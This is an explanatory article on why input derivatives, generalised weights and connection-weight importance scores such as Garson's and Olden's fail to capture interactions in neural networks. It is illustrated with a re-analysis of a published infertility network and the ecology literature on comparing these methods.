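# Generalised weights and input derivatives as explanations of neural networks, and why they miss interactions

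## What derivatives, weights and interactions are

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes on a transformed version of the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the known outcomes in a set of examples. A small medical network might estimate the probability of infertility from a woman's age and obstetric history, while a language model takes in text and gives probabilities for the next word. The first may have a dozen weights and the second billions, but in both it is hard to tell from the weights how changing one input would change the output.

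Researchers have therefore looked for summaries that describe a network one input at a time. Some use derivatives, the rates at which the output changes as a single input changes. Others multiply and add the weights along the routes from an input to the output. Both kinds give each input its own score or curve, which works well as long as an input has the same effect whatever values the others take. But if a drug helps only the carriers of one gene variant, the size of its effect depends on the gene, and separate scores for the drug and the gene describe that effect badly. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction. A summary that omits interactions leaves out part of the reason for using a network, since a network can approximate interactions that the analyst would have to write into a regression model by hand, as Zivich and Naimi (2024) explain in *A primer on neural networks*.

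### A network with one hidden layer

Between the inputs and the output of a typical small network sits one layer of hidden units. Günther and Fritsch (2010), in *neuralnet*, an article on a software package for the statistical language R, give the formula for such a network. In two steps, and with slightly different letters, it reads:

hⱼ = σ(w₀ⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + wₙⱼxₙ)

p = σ(v₀ + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ)

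The network has inputs x₁ to xₙ and m hidden units, and hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j. The connection weight wᵢⱼ multiplies the signal from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ multiplies the signal from hidden unit j to the output. The constants w₀ⱼ and v₀ are intercepts. The logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. For example, it takes −4 to about 0.02, 0 to 0.5 and 4 to about 0.98.

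Without the hidden layer, the inputs go straight to the output, and only one line remains:

p = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

This is ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It is easiest to read in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 (odds of nine to one) has log-odds of about 2.2, and 0.1 has log-odds of about −2.2. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability, so the log-odds here are w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. One more unit of x₁ adds w₁ to the log-odds for every patient, whatever the values of the other inputs. The intercept and one coefficient per input completely describe the model.

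The equivalence also holds for other kinds of regression. Zivich and Naimi fitted a network without a hidden layer to data on 5,092 American adults, predicting a form of cholesterol from age, gender, weight and height. The output was a weighted sum with no logistic curve, and the weights matched the coefficients of a standard linear regression.

Even in logistic regression, an input's effect on the probability varies from person to person. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 adds about 23 percentage points, while raising them from 3 to 4 adds about 3. Whether two inputs interact can therefore depend on the scale used to measure the output. This complication matters most for genes and environment.

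With the hidden layer back in place, each input has one weight for each hidden unit, and each weight acts through a nonlinear activation function. Günther and Fritsch warn that the weights can then no longer be interpreted like regression coefficients.

### Sensitivities

A derivative takes the coefficient's place. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) defines the sensitivity of an output to an input as its partial derivative at a given data point, or the rate at which the output changes with that input while the others stay fixed. The chain rule, which multiplies the rates along a path through the network, gives its value.

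Suppose input i rises by a tiny amount. The sum going into hidden unit j rises by wᵢⱼ times that amount. The unit then passes this change through its logistic curve, whose slope at height hⱼ is hⱼ(1 − hⱼ). The connection to the output multiplies the result by vⱼ. Each hidden unit offers one such route, so the contributions add up, and at the end the output's own logistic curve multiplies the total by its slope, p(1 − p):

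∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × [v₁h₁(1 − h₁)wᵢ₁ + … + vₘhₘ(1 − hₘ)wᵢₘ]

Taking the derivative of the log-odds instead of the probability removes the factor p(1 − p) and leaves only the term in brackets. This term is the generalised weight, the measure used in the infertility case.

The weights in this formula are fixed, but the slopes hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) depend on all the inputs together. For example, suppose a network has a single hidden unit, two inputs with weights of 4 each, an intercept of −2 into the unit, and a weight of 3 from the unit to the output. When x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0, the sum into the unit is 0, the slope of its curve is 0.25, and the log-odds rise at a rate of 3 × 0.25 × 4 = 3 per unit of x₁. When x₂ is 1 and x₁ is still 0.5, the sum is 4, the curve is almost flat, which engineers call saturation, and the rate is about 0.2. Changing the second input has removed nearly all of the first input's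 effect, even though the weights are the same.

Any sensitivity depends on the units of the input. An effect per gram is a thousandth of an effect per kilogram, so Pizarroso and colleagues advise putting all inputs on a common scale first. A sensitivity is also a rate of change at a single point, which makes it a poor guide to the effect of a one-unit change. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) show a curve where using the slope at 0.5 to estimate the change between 0.5 and 1.5 gives an error almost as large as the true change. They prefer to compute the difference between two predictions instead of using derivatives.

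### Curvature and interaction

A network's sensitivities usually differ from one data point to the next, and they can do so for two separate reasons. One is curvature, where an input's effect changes with its own value. For example, the tenth year of smoking may do more harm than the first. The other is interaction, where an input's effect changes with the value of a different input. *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models* (Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, 2012) connects the two by describing a squared term in a regression as an interaction of a variable with itself.

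The spread of the sensitivities does not distinguish curvature from interaction. The function ½x₁² has only curvature, while the product x₁x₂ has only interaction. Their sensitivities to x₁ are x₁ and x₂ respectively, so if the two inputs have the same distribution in the data, the histograms of these sensitivities look the same. To tell the two cases apart, one has to hold x₁ fixed and check whether the sensitivity to x₁ changes with x₂. It does not change if the function is additive in x₁, meaning that it is the sum of a part that involves only x₁ and a part that does not involve x₁. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to another R package, recommends derivatives as a check on additivity for this reason.

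The mixed second derivative of a function f, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, is the rate at which f's sensitivity to x₁ changes with x₂. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) define two numerical inputs as interacting if the average square of this derivative is above zero, which means the derivative is nonzero over some part of the data's range. The derivative is squared so that positive and negative values don't cancel in the average.

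Many inputs are not numerical in this sense. A patient carries a gene variant or does not, and there is no infinitesimal step between the two. Differences then do the work of derivatives. Let the first input change from a to b and the second from a′ to b′. The interaction contrast is

f(b,b′) − f(b,a′) − f(a,b′) + f(a,a′)

which equals the effect of changing both inputs together minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Suppose a disease strikes 1 percent of people with neither of two risk factors, 3 percent of those with only the first, 2 percent of those with only the second and 10 percent of those with both. Together the factors add 9 percentage points. Separately they add 2 and 1. The contrast is 6 points. The name comes from epidemiology, where *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* applies the same formula to the risks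 of disease under two binary factors.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, show how the two definitions are related. The four terms of the contrast are the heights of the function above the corners of a rectangle. When the rectangle is small, the contrast divided by the rectangle's area approximates the mixed second derivative. When the rectangle is large, a contrast of zero means that a flat plane fits through all four heights. For a smooth function, the contrast exactly equals the mixed second derivative integrated over the rectangle. A nonzero contrast therefore proves that there is an interaction, but a contrast of zero could also result from positive and negative interactions cancelling inside the rectangle.

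### The product and exclusive-or

The product f = x₁x₂ is the simplest function with an interaction. Its sensitivity to x₁ is x₂ and to x₂ is x₁, so both are zero at the origin. Someone using these sensitivities to explain the function there would conclude that neither input matters. Raising either input alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both takes it to 1. The interaction contrast for that move is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, including the origin.

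Exclusive-or is a logical function of two yes-or-no inputs, with the value 1 when exactly one of them is 1. As a formula it is f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The sensitivities are 1 − 2x₂ to the first input and 1 − 2x₁ to the second, which gives these values at the four possible cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Sensitivity to x₁ | Sensitivity to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
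| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the last two columns averages to zero. Scholbeck and colleagues warn of this cancellation, where averaging effects of opposite sign falsely suggests that an input has no influence. Averaging the absolute values of the sensitivities gives 1 for each input. This shows that both inputs matter, but not that they interact, because the sum x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, gives the same two averages.

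Taking the derivative at the average data point is no better. If the four cases are equally common, the average point is the centre, (0.5, 0.5), where both sensitivities are zero. The centre also corresponds to no actual case. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues mention that some researchers object for a similar reason to effects calculated for a person who is 30 percent female. Yet the interaction contrast over the four corners is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the largest possible magnitude for outputs between 0 and 1.

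*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) notes that one-variable effects are constant under exclusive-or even when the inputs are independent, and attributes this to the function itself rather than to correlation between the inputs. Measures other than derivatives have the same problem. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), every measure of dependence between the output and a single input, including ordinary correlation, was zero. The built-in importance score of XGBoost, a popular program that learns decision trees, assigned all the importance to one of the two inputs.

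The formula for exclusive-or is one of many smooth surfaces through the same four corners, and a trained network may learn a different one. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) plots a network that represents exclusive-or and is saturated at all four data points. On such a surface, the sensitivities at the corners are close to zero instead of 1 or −1, and their signs show no pattern.

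### Derivatives at every point and at a few

Derivatives do carry information about interactions. Suppose someone knows the two sensitivities of exclusive-or at every point of the square but has never seen the function. From (0, 0) to (1, 0), the sensitivity to x₁ is 1 all the way, so the output rises by 1. From (1, 0) to (1, 1), the sensitivity to x₂ is −1, so the output falls by 1. The sensitivities along the other two sides give the output at (0, 1) in the same way. All four outputs are then known relative to the output at (0, 0), which is enough to calculate the contrast of −2.

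For any differentiable function, adding up the sensitivities along a path likewise gives the difference in output between the path's ends. The derivatives at every point therefore determine the function up to a constant, which cancels in the interaction contrast because it is added twice and subtracted twice. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) uses this principle to warn companies that explaining a model's outputs can reveal a model they want to keep secret. The paper gives an algorithm that provably learns a network with one hidden layer from the network's derivatives at inputs that the algorithm chooses. The number of inputs it needs does not grow with the number of variables.

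Explanations ordinarily contain far less. An additive function can always fit the derivatives at a single point equally well. At (2, 3), the product x₁x₂ has the value 6 and derivatives of 3 and 2, and so does 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, in which the inputs do not interact. Similarly, a constant function fits the averages in the exclusive-or table as well as exclusive-or does.

Plots of one variable lose the interaction in a similar way. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input moves, while the other inputs keep their values from the data. If the second input of exclusive-or equals 1 in a share q of cases, the plot for the first input is a straight line with slope 1 − 2q. The line rises when q is 0.2, is flat at 0.5 and falls at 0.8, although the function does not change. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) demonstrates the effect on a related function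 of two continuous inputs, where the height of the plot at a given value of the first input depends solely on the distribution of the second. It therefore matters at which points each method in the following cases takes the derivative, and how it uses the resulting values.

Plotting two inputs at once would show the whole function in this example, but it would not reveal the interaction in the three-input version, whose output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Averaging over any one of those inputs gives ½, whatever the other two are. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use this function as a minimal test in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They prove that several established interaction scores for pairs of inputs are exactly zero on it, and that others give each pair a value of ¼ or −¼, although the interaction exists only among all three inputs.

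## Generalised weights in a network that predicts infertility

Günther and Fritsch trained a small network to estimate the probability that a woman is infertile from her age and obstetric history. They printed all 13 of the network's weights, so anyone can recompute its predictions and compare them with the published interpretation. Generalised weights are the derivatives of the log-odds with respect to the inputs, calculated at every observation. With 248 women and four inputs, this gives 992 numbers, or 248 per input. It is unclear how much of this information is lost when people plot and interpret the generalised weights.

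### Origins

Orna and Nathan Intrator introduced generalised weights. In *Training of Neural Networks*, the manual for the neuralnet package, Fritsch, Guenther and Wright (2019) trace them to a 1993 conference paper. The Intrators explain in *Interpreting neural-network results* (2001) that networks were of limited use in medical and social research because they gave predictions without describing how the inputs relate to the outcome.

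The main obstacle was instability, meaning that two networks trained on the same data may imply different effects for the same input. Training starts from random weights and stops when small changes no longer reduce the error, which can happen at many different sets of weights.

Günther and Fritsch trained the same kind of network on the infertility data with three algorithms. One run reached an error of 125.2, and the other two stopped at about 158.09. The error is the cross-entropy, which is the sum over all the women of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each woman's actual status. A model that ignores the inputs and gives every woman the same probability, 83/248, also has an error of 158.09. Two of the three networks had therefore learned practically nothing, and their generalised weights would make every input look unimportant.

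The Intrators called their remedy "robustification" in *Robust Interpretation of Neural Network models* (1997). It belongs to a line of work on averaging networks that Nathan Intrator describes on his web page *Research Interests*. Averaging reduces random error most when the networks' errors are independent, and adding noise during training is one way to make them independent. If the errors were fully independent, averaging 25 networks would reduce the typical random error to a fifth of a single network's. In a conference abstract listed in *Abstracts and Deadlines*, he adds that training on noisy random resamples of the data works best together with averaging and regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions.

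Averaging over networks need not remove interactions, unlike averaging over people. If an analyst averages the log-odds from many networks, the derivative of that average for a given woman is the average of the networks' derivatives for her, and this can still differ between women.

The Intrators tested their method on simulated data from known models, where they could compare the interpretation with the truth. They also applied it to a network that predicted death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. They claimed that their plots could reveal interactions, and the keywords in a catalogue entry for *Interpreting neural-network results* include "interaction effects" and "splitlevel plots". The second term seems to mean separate plots of one input's generalised weights for different levels of another input.

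The 1997 paper warns that analysts may misinterpret a network that approximates the true model less robustly. The 2001 paper considers the interpretation reliable if the networks are regularised enough, and adds that they must include skip-layer connections, which run directly from the inputs to the output.

### The formula

The generalised weight is the term in brackets in the earlier formula for sensitivities. In a more compact notation, it reads:

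w̃ᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ σ′(zⱼ) wᵢⱼ

Here zⱼ is the weighted sum that goes into hidden unit j, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 at its steepest and close to 0 where the unit is saturated.

In the formula, a skip-layer connection from input i directly to the output adds a constant to w̃ᵢ, so the input can keep a steady effect even when every hidden unit is saturated. The networks that Günther and Fritsch describe have no such connections, so all their generalised weights go to zero when the hidden units saturate.

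With a single hidden unit, the sum has only one term, so the ratio of two inputs' generalised weights is w₁₁/w₂₁ for every observation. One hidden unit is the default in neuralnet, and with this default each input's generalised weights are the same set of numbers multiplied by a different constant.

The R function *calculate.generalized.weights* divides the slope of the output unit by p(1 − p) and passes the result back through the weights. For a logistic output the slope is p(1 − p), so the division leaves 1 and the function gives the same result as the formula above. The division makes no sense for an output that is not a probability. An output of 2, for example, would make p(1 − p) negative and reverse the sign of every generalised weight. Users of neuralnet have to switch off its default linear output to get probabilities, as Günther and Fritsch did.

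### The usual reading rules

Günther and Fritsch compare a generalised weight to a regression coefficient, except that it depends on all the other inputs. Following the Intrators, they take a small variance in the weights across observations as a sign that the input has a linear effect. In *Neural networks*, a tutorial for clinical researchers, Zhang likewise says that an input has no effect on the outcome if its generalised weights are all approximately zero, and that its "independent effect" is nonlinear if the weights have a large variance.

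The variance rule is correct when the variance is zero. If an input's generalised weight is the same everywhere, the log-odds change at a constant rate with that input, whatever the values of the others, so its effect involves neither curvature nor interaction on the log-odds scale. But a large variance can come from either curvature or interaction, and calling it nonlinearity suggests curvature. An input that interacts with others also has no single independent effect.

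The rule about values near zero has two weaknesses. Generalised weights, like all sensitivities, depend on the units of the input. They can also be small at every observation because the hidden units are saturated there, even though the prediction differs greatly between observations. The problem in the infertility network is the units of measurement, because age is in years.

### The data and the weights

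The data come from a study in Athens by Trichopoulos, Handanos and colleagues (1976), *Induced Abortion and Secondary Infertility*. The patients had conceived before but had then tried for at least 18 months without success. For each of 83 patients, the researchers found two women who had remained fertile. R's copy of the data omits one woman, leaving 248 women.

The inputs are age in years, parity, and the numbers of earlier induced and spontaneous abortions, with 2 standing for two or more. Parity here means the number of previous pregnancies, including those that ended in abortion. The network has two hidden units, with these weights:

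| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 5.594 | 1.061 |
| Age | −0.118 | 2.926 |
| Parity | 1.766 | 0.260 |
| Induced abortions | −2.200 | −0.120 |
| Spontaneous abortions | −3.369 | −0.033 |
| Weight to the output | −5.141 | 2.623 |

The intercept of the output unit is 0.722.

Hidden unit 2 only adds a constant. The youngest recorded age is 21, and 21 × 2.926 is about 61. The sum going into the unit is above 60 for every woman, where the logistic curve is flat and the unit's output is 1 to more than 20 decimal places. This is probably because the network received age in raw years. The package draws its starting weights from a standard normal distribution, so multiplying one by an age of 30 or 40 will often saturate a unit before training begins. The slope is then almost zero, and training can barely change the weights into that unit. Age's largest connection weight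 leads into this unit, so a score that multiplies connection weights would include an effect of age that never reaches the output.

With hidden unit 2 fixed at 1, the whole network reduces to

log-odds = 3.346 − 5.141 × h₁

Only hidden unit 1 responds to the inputs. As its output falls from 1 to 0, the predicted probability rises from 0.14 to 0.97. Abortions and age lower its output and so raise the prediction, while parity does the opposite.

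Since only one unit is active, the four generalised weights have the same ratios for every woman. The weight for parity is −15.02 times the weight for age, the weight for induced abortions is 18.71 times it, and the weight for spontaneous abortions is 28.66 times it. The printed weights for age and parity are 0.0089 and −0.1330 for the first woman in the data, and 0.1493 and −2.2422 for the second. Both pairs match the ratio of −15.02 within rounding. The four published plots therefore show the same 248 numbers on different scales.

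### Whether age has an effect

Günther and Fritsch conclude from the plots that age has no effect, because its generalised weights are all nearly zero. But the predictions they print show that age does change the network's output. For a woman whose one previous pregnancy ended in an induced abortion, the network gives a probability of infertility of 0.193 at age 22 and 0.620 at age 42.

Her generalised weight for age is 0.04 at 22 and 0.15 at 42, and averages 0.096 between those ages. Each weight is an effect per year, so even values that look negligible can add up to a large effect. Twenty years at 0.096 add 1.92 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds almost sevenfold.

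The effect is hard to see because Günther and Fritsch drew all four plots on the same vertical scale, from −2.5 to 5. The slope of hidden unit 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so age's generalised weight cannot exceed 5.141 × 0.25 × 0.118, or about 0.15, which is 2 percent of the plot's height. According to Fritsch and colleagues, the plotting function's default is to end the axis at the highest value for the chosen input. With that default, age's points would have filled their plot.

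The same problem affects the test for nonlinearity. Günther and Fritsch infer nonlinear effects for the two kinds of abortion because the variance of their generalised weights is greater than one. When age is measured in years, its generalised weights lie between 0 and 0.15, so their variance cannot exceed 0.006. Yet because of the fixed ratios, they vary exactly as much, relative to their average, as the weights of the other inputs. Dividing the standard deviation by the average would have treated all four inputs alike.

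These data cannot show whether age affects infertility in women. Trichopoulos and colleagues matched each patient with women who were within three years of her age and had the same number of previous pregnancies and a similar level of education. R Documentation's *infert*, the page describing R's copy of the data, defines age as the patient's age, so the women in a matched set share one recorded age. As a result of this matching, about a third of the women at every recorded age are patients. A comparison within matched sets, the usual method for such data today, could not estimate an effect of age.

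Matching can produce an effect in a model, as it does for parity. At each parity, too, a third of the women are patients, yet parity has large negative generalised weights. Women with more pregnancies have had more opportunities for abortion. If abortions raise the model's prediction, parity must therefore lower it, or the average prediction would be too high for women with many pregnancies. The effect of age in the network may come from a similar adjustment, or from chance.

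Neuralnet can calculate confidence intervals for the weights, but the theory behind them requires a network without irrelevant units. Günther and Fritsch therefore removed age, which they had concluded was irrelevant, and trained a new network on the other three inputs. The manual by Fritsch and colleagues also leaves age out of its examples for these data. In the original network, however, the irrelevant unit was hidden unit 2. Its output is always 1, so one could add any number to its output weight and subtract the same number from the output intercept without changing the predictions.

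### The interaction between the two kinds of abortion

Günther and Fritsch also print predictions for four hypothetical women aged 22 with a parity of 1. These are the four predictions needed for an interaction contrast. The generalised weights in the last two columns are calculated from the printed connection weights.

| Induced | Spontaneous | Probability | Log-odds | Generalised weight, induced | Generalised weight, spontaneous |
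|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.148 | −1.75 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.193 | −1.43 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.314 | −0.78 | 1.79 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.852 | 1.75 | 2.42 | 3.71 |

An induced abortion alone adds 0.32 to the log-odds, and a spontaneous abortion alone adds 0.97. Together they add 3.50. The interaction contrast is the difference, 3.50 − 0.32 − 0.97 = 2.21. Without an interaction, the two together would multiply the odds by 3.6, but in the network they multiply the odds by 33.

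The contrast is also large on the probability scale, at 49 percentage points. Log-odds are the better scale here because the researchers chose how many fertile women to include. Recruiting four per patient instead of two would have lowered all the probabilities, but it would only have shifted the intercept of the log-odds, which cancels in the contrast.

The S-shaped curve of hidden unit 1 produces the interaction. With no abortions, the sum going into the unit is 4.8, on the flat upper part of the curve, and the output is 0.99. An induced abortion lowers the sum to 2.6 and the output to 0.93. A spontaneous abortion lowers the sum to 1.4 and the output to 0.80. Either one alone leaves the unit on the upper part of the curve, but together they lower the sum to −0.8, past the steepest point, and the output drops to 0.31.

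The generalised weights reflect this change. If the number of spontaneous abortions rises from 0 to 1 while the number of induced abortions stays at 0, the generalised weight of induced abortions rises from 0.09 to 1.79. Curvature in the effect of induced abortions cannot explain this rise, because their number has not changed. Yet Günther and Fritsch describe the spread of these weights only as a nonlinear effect, and say of the four predictions only that the probability increases with the number of abortions.

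The table also shows that a derivative can be a poor estimate of the change produced by one whole abortion. For a woman who has had no induced or spontaneous abortions, the generalised weight of spontaneous abortions is 0.14, but one spontaneous abortion raises the log-odds by 0.97, nearly seven times as much. The derivative is the slope at zero, where the curve is nearly flat, and the curve gets steeper between zero and one.

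Günther and Fritsch introduce the four women as combinations missing from the data, and no woman in the data has a recorded age of 22. They also describe parity as the number of births, but by the original definition a parity of 1 means one pregnancy. One of the four women is therefore impossible, because she has a parity of 1 and two abortions. Her prediction of 0.852 accounts for most of the contrast.

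The interaction also appears for other women. The data include women aged 32 with two previous pregnancies, who could have had no abortions, one of either kind, or one of each. For such a woman, the network gives a probability of infertility of 0.145 with no abortions, 0.170 with one induced abortion, 0.235 with one spontaneous abortion and 0.739 with one of each. The contrast is 2.03 in log-odds.

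The network's interaction is still weak evidence of an interaction in women. In the original study, only 5 patients and 11 of the fertile women had had exactly one induced and one spontaneous abortion. Trichopoulos and colleagues estimated relative risks of 3.1 for one induced abortion, 7.5 for one spontaneous abortion and 3.9 for one of each, all compared with women who had had neither. In natural logarithms, these give an interaction contrast of about −1.8, which has the opposite sign to the network's.

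The two figures measure slightly different things. The network's figure compares women of the same parity. The other compares women with one abortion of each kind, who must have been pregnant at least twice, with a group that includes women who had been pregnant only once. Trichopoulos and colleagues warn that their design cannot assess one kind of abortion while controlling for the other. The contrast of about 2 is certainly a property of the trained network, but showing that the two kinds of abortion reinforce each other would take better data.

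### Plotting against a second input

Defenders of generalised weights can fairly reply that the interaction is in the numbers and needs only a better plot. At age 32 and parity 2, the generalised weight of induced abortions takes these values:

| | No spontaneous | One spontaneous | Two spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No induced | 0.05 | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| One induced | 0.44 | 2.80 | |
| Two induced | 2.26 | | |

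The empty cells would need more than two pregnancies. The weight changes down the first column with the number of induced abortions itself, which is curvature, and across the first row with the number of spontaneous abortions, which is interaction. The variance of all six values mixes curvature with interaction.

The standard plot in neuralnet partly separates them. It places each woman's value of one input on the horizontal axis and her generalised weight for that input on the vertical axis. All the women with no induced abortions are on one vertical line, and if the points on that line are at different heights, some other input must be changing the effect. So the plot can show that there is an interaction, but not which input is responsible. Fritsch and colleagues describe settings for one covariate and one response at a time, but none for a second covariate. Colouring the points by the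 number of spontaneous abortions, or drawing a separate plot for each number, would show whether that input is responsible.

An analyst can also plot differences between predictions, which suit counts better than derivatives do. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) proposes plotting how much the prediction changes when one input rises by a chosen number of units. The analyst can show an interaction by fixing a second input at a few values and drawing the effect for each.

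Applying this approach to age in the infertility network, with a step of 20 years, would have prevented the published conclusion. Age has a considerable effect in this network, and the size of the effect depends on the woman's history. For women with a parity of 1, going from age 22 to 42 adds 0.38 to the log-odds if they have had no abortion, 1.92 if they have had an induced abortion and 2.69 if they have had a spontaneous one.

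Colouring the plot by a second input may still not be enough. At age 32, the contrast between the two kinds of abortion is 2.03 for women with two previous pregnancies, 0.74 for those with three and 0.15 for those with four, because each further pregnancy moves hidden unit 1 back towards the flat part of its curve. A plot coloured only by spontaneous abortions would mix these groups. A separate plot for each number of previous pregnancies would avoid this, but with 248 women some plots would contain very few points.

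## Importance scores built from connection weights: the comparison in ecology

The infertility network has 248 generalised weights per input, and the analyst must decide how to plot them. Ecologists and hydrologists have often preferred a single importance score per input, calculated from the connection weights alone. These weights are the same for every observation, so the score can be calculated without data and stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. An interaction could at most make that single score larger or smaller.

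### Two ways of combining the weights

In the algorithm that Garson published in 1991, the inputs divide up the influence of each hidden unit. An input's share of a unit is the absolute value of its weight into that unit, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the inputs' weights into it. Multiplying each share by the absolute value of the unit's output weight, and adding over the hidden units, gives

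Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| × |wᵢⱼ| / (|w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + … + |wₙⱼ|)

Dividing each Gᵢ by the sum of all the Gᵢ turns the results into percentages. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of breaking down plant material with acid, uses this formula to rank six inputs.

Other researchers use Garson's name for a different calculation. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, multiply each weight by the output weight before calculating the shares. The output weight then cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so every hidden unit counts equally, even one whose output weight is close to zero. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* writes out this simplification. In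 a network with several outputs, this calculation would give an input the same importance for all of them.

Both versions discard the signs of the weights. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two routes should partly offset each other. As Kingston and colleagues point out, Garson's algorithm adds them up instead. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, recommend keeping the signs:

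Cᵢ = v₁wᵢ₁ + v₂wᵢ₂ + … + vₘwᵢₘ

This sum is the importance score in the connection weight method, also called Olden's method. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that it ignores intercepts and activation functions. The generalised weight is the same sum with each term multiplied by the slope of the hidden unit, so Olden's score is the generalised weight with every slope set to 1.

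If the activation functions were straight lines with a slope of 1, the scores would be exact regression coefficients. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* describes this linear case, in which an analyst can read each input's contribution from the coefficients. But a network with linear activation functions has no interactions between its inputs.

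### The scores of the infertility network

Applied to the printed weights of the infertility network, the formulas give these scores:

| | Age | Parity | Induced abortions | Spontaneous abortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson, with output weights | 31% | 18% | 21% | 30% |
| Garson, output weights cancelled | 45% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Garson, hidden unit 1 only | 2% | 24% | 30% | 45% |
| Olden | 8.3 | −8.4 | 11.0 | 17.2 |
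| Olden, hidden unit 1 only | 0.6 | −9.1 | 11.3 | 17.3 |

Günther and Fritsch concluded that age had no effect, yet both versions of Garson's algorithm rank it as the most important input. Pizarroso and colleagues describe a third version, which adds up the absolute products without first dividing each hidden unit into shares. Taken literally, this version gives age an importance of 18 percent and ranks it last.

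Nearly all of age's score comes from hidden unit 2, which is saturated and so only adds a constant to the log-odds. Age's weight into this unit is 2.926, and the unit's output weight is 2.623. Their product, 7.67, is 93 percent of age's Olden score, and the unit supplies 97 percent of age's score in the first row. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) warns that a unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance once the unit is inactive. The warning concerns networks with many layers, but the problem can arise with only one hidden layer.

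The predictions for women aged 22 and 42 showed that age matters in this network. So the high scores lead to a better conclusion than the published one, but for the wrong reason. Dividing age's Olden score by 4 gives its generalised weight at a point where both hidden units are at their steepest, which would require a negative age. That weight is about 2.1 per year, around 14 times the largest value possible for any woman in the data.

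Olden's method does better for the other three inputs. Almost all of their scores come from hidden unit 1, and the signs correctly show that abortions raise the prediction and parity lowers it.

### Different weights with the same predictions

Hidden unit 2's output is always 1, so changing its output weight leaves every woman's prediction the same if the output intercept changes to compensate. Changing the weight from 2.623 to −2.623 and the intercept from 0.722 to 5.968 lowers age's Olden score from 8.3 to −7.1. Setting the weight to zero and the intercept to 3.345 gives a score of 0.6. The three networks make the same predictions, but judging by their Olden scores, age seems to raise the risk strongly in the first, lower it strongly in the second and hardly matter in the third.

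Changing an input's units has a similar effect. If age were in decades instead of years, its connection weights would need to be ten times as large to give the same predictions. Garson's algorithm would then give age 42 percent of the total importance instead of 31, and its Olden score would be 83, by far the largest of the four. Putting the inputs on a common scale before training would remove this ambiguity, but not the one caused by the saturated unit.

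On a forum for the statistical software SAS, the user rboire proposed measuring an input's importance by adding up the absolute weights that leave it. Wendy Czika of SAS replied that the company does not generally advise this, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Her colleague Brett Wujek added that the only real way to follow an input's influence to the output is to apply the chain rule through all the layers, which gives the output's sensitivity to that input. He suggested training a decision tree on the network's predictions instead.

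Beck's *NeuralNetTools* describes the usual R package for these scores, which draws networks, calculates importance from their weights and varies the inputs to see how the output responds. The package's manual page, *Variable importance using connection weights*, tells users to interpret only the relative sign and size of the scores within a model, and not to compare scores between models. This warning is only partial, because even the relative sign is unsafe to interpret in the infertility network, where age can have a positive or a negative score without any change in the predictions.

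The manual page's first example probably has the same fault. It lists nine weights for a network with two inputs and two hidden units, starting with an intercept of 13.12 for the first hidden unit. That unit is saturated unless the inputs take large negative values. Olden's method gives scores of −0.93 and −0.21, which makes the first input look more than four times as important as the second. Without the first hidden unit, the scores are −0.15 and −0.13.

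### The dispute over field data and simulations

The main argument for Olden's method comes from a dispute in the journal *Ecological Modelling*. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods for explaining neural networks in ecology, including one that used partial derivatives of the output and another that used the connection weights.

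Olden and colleagues objected that the comparison used an empirical dataset. Nobody knows the true importance of the variables in such data, so a comparison can show that the methods disagree but not which is right. Olden and colleagues therefore simulated data with numerical relationships they had defined, and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking.

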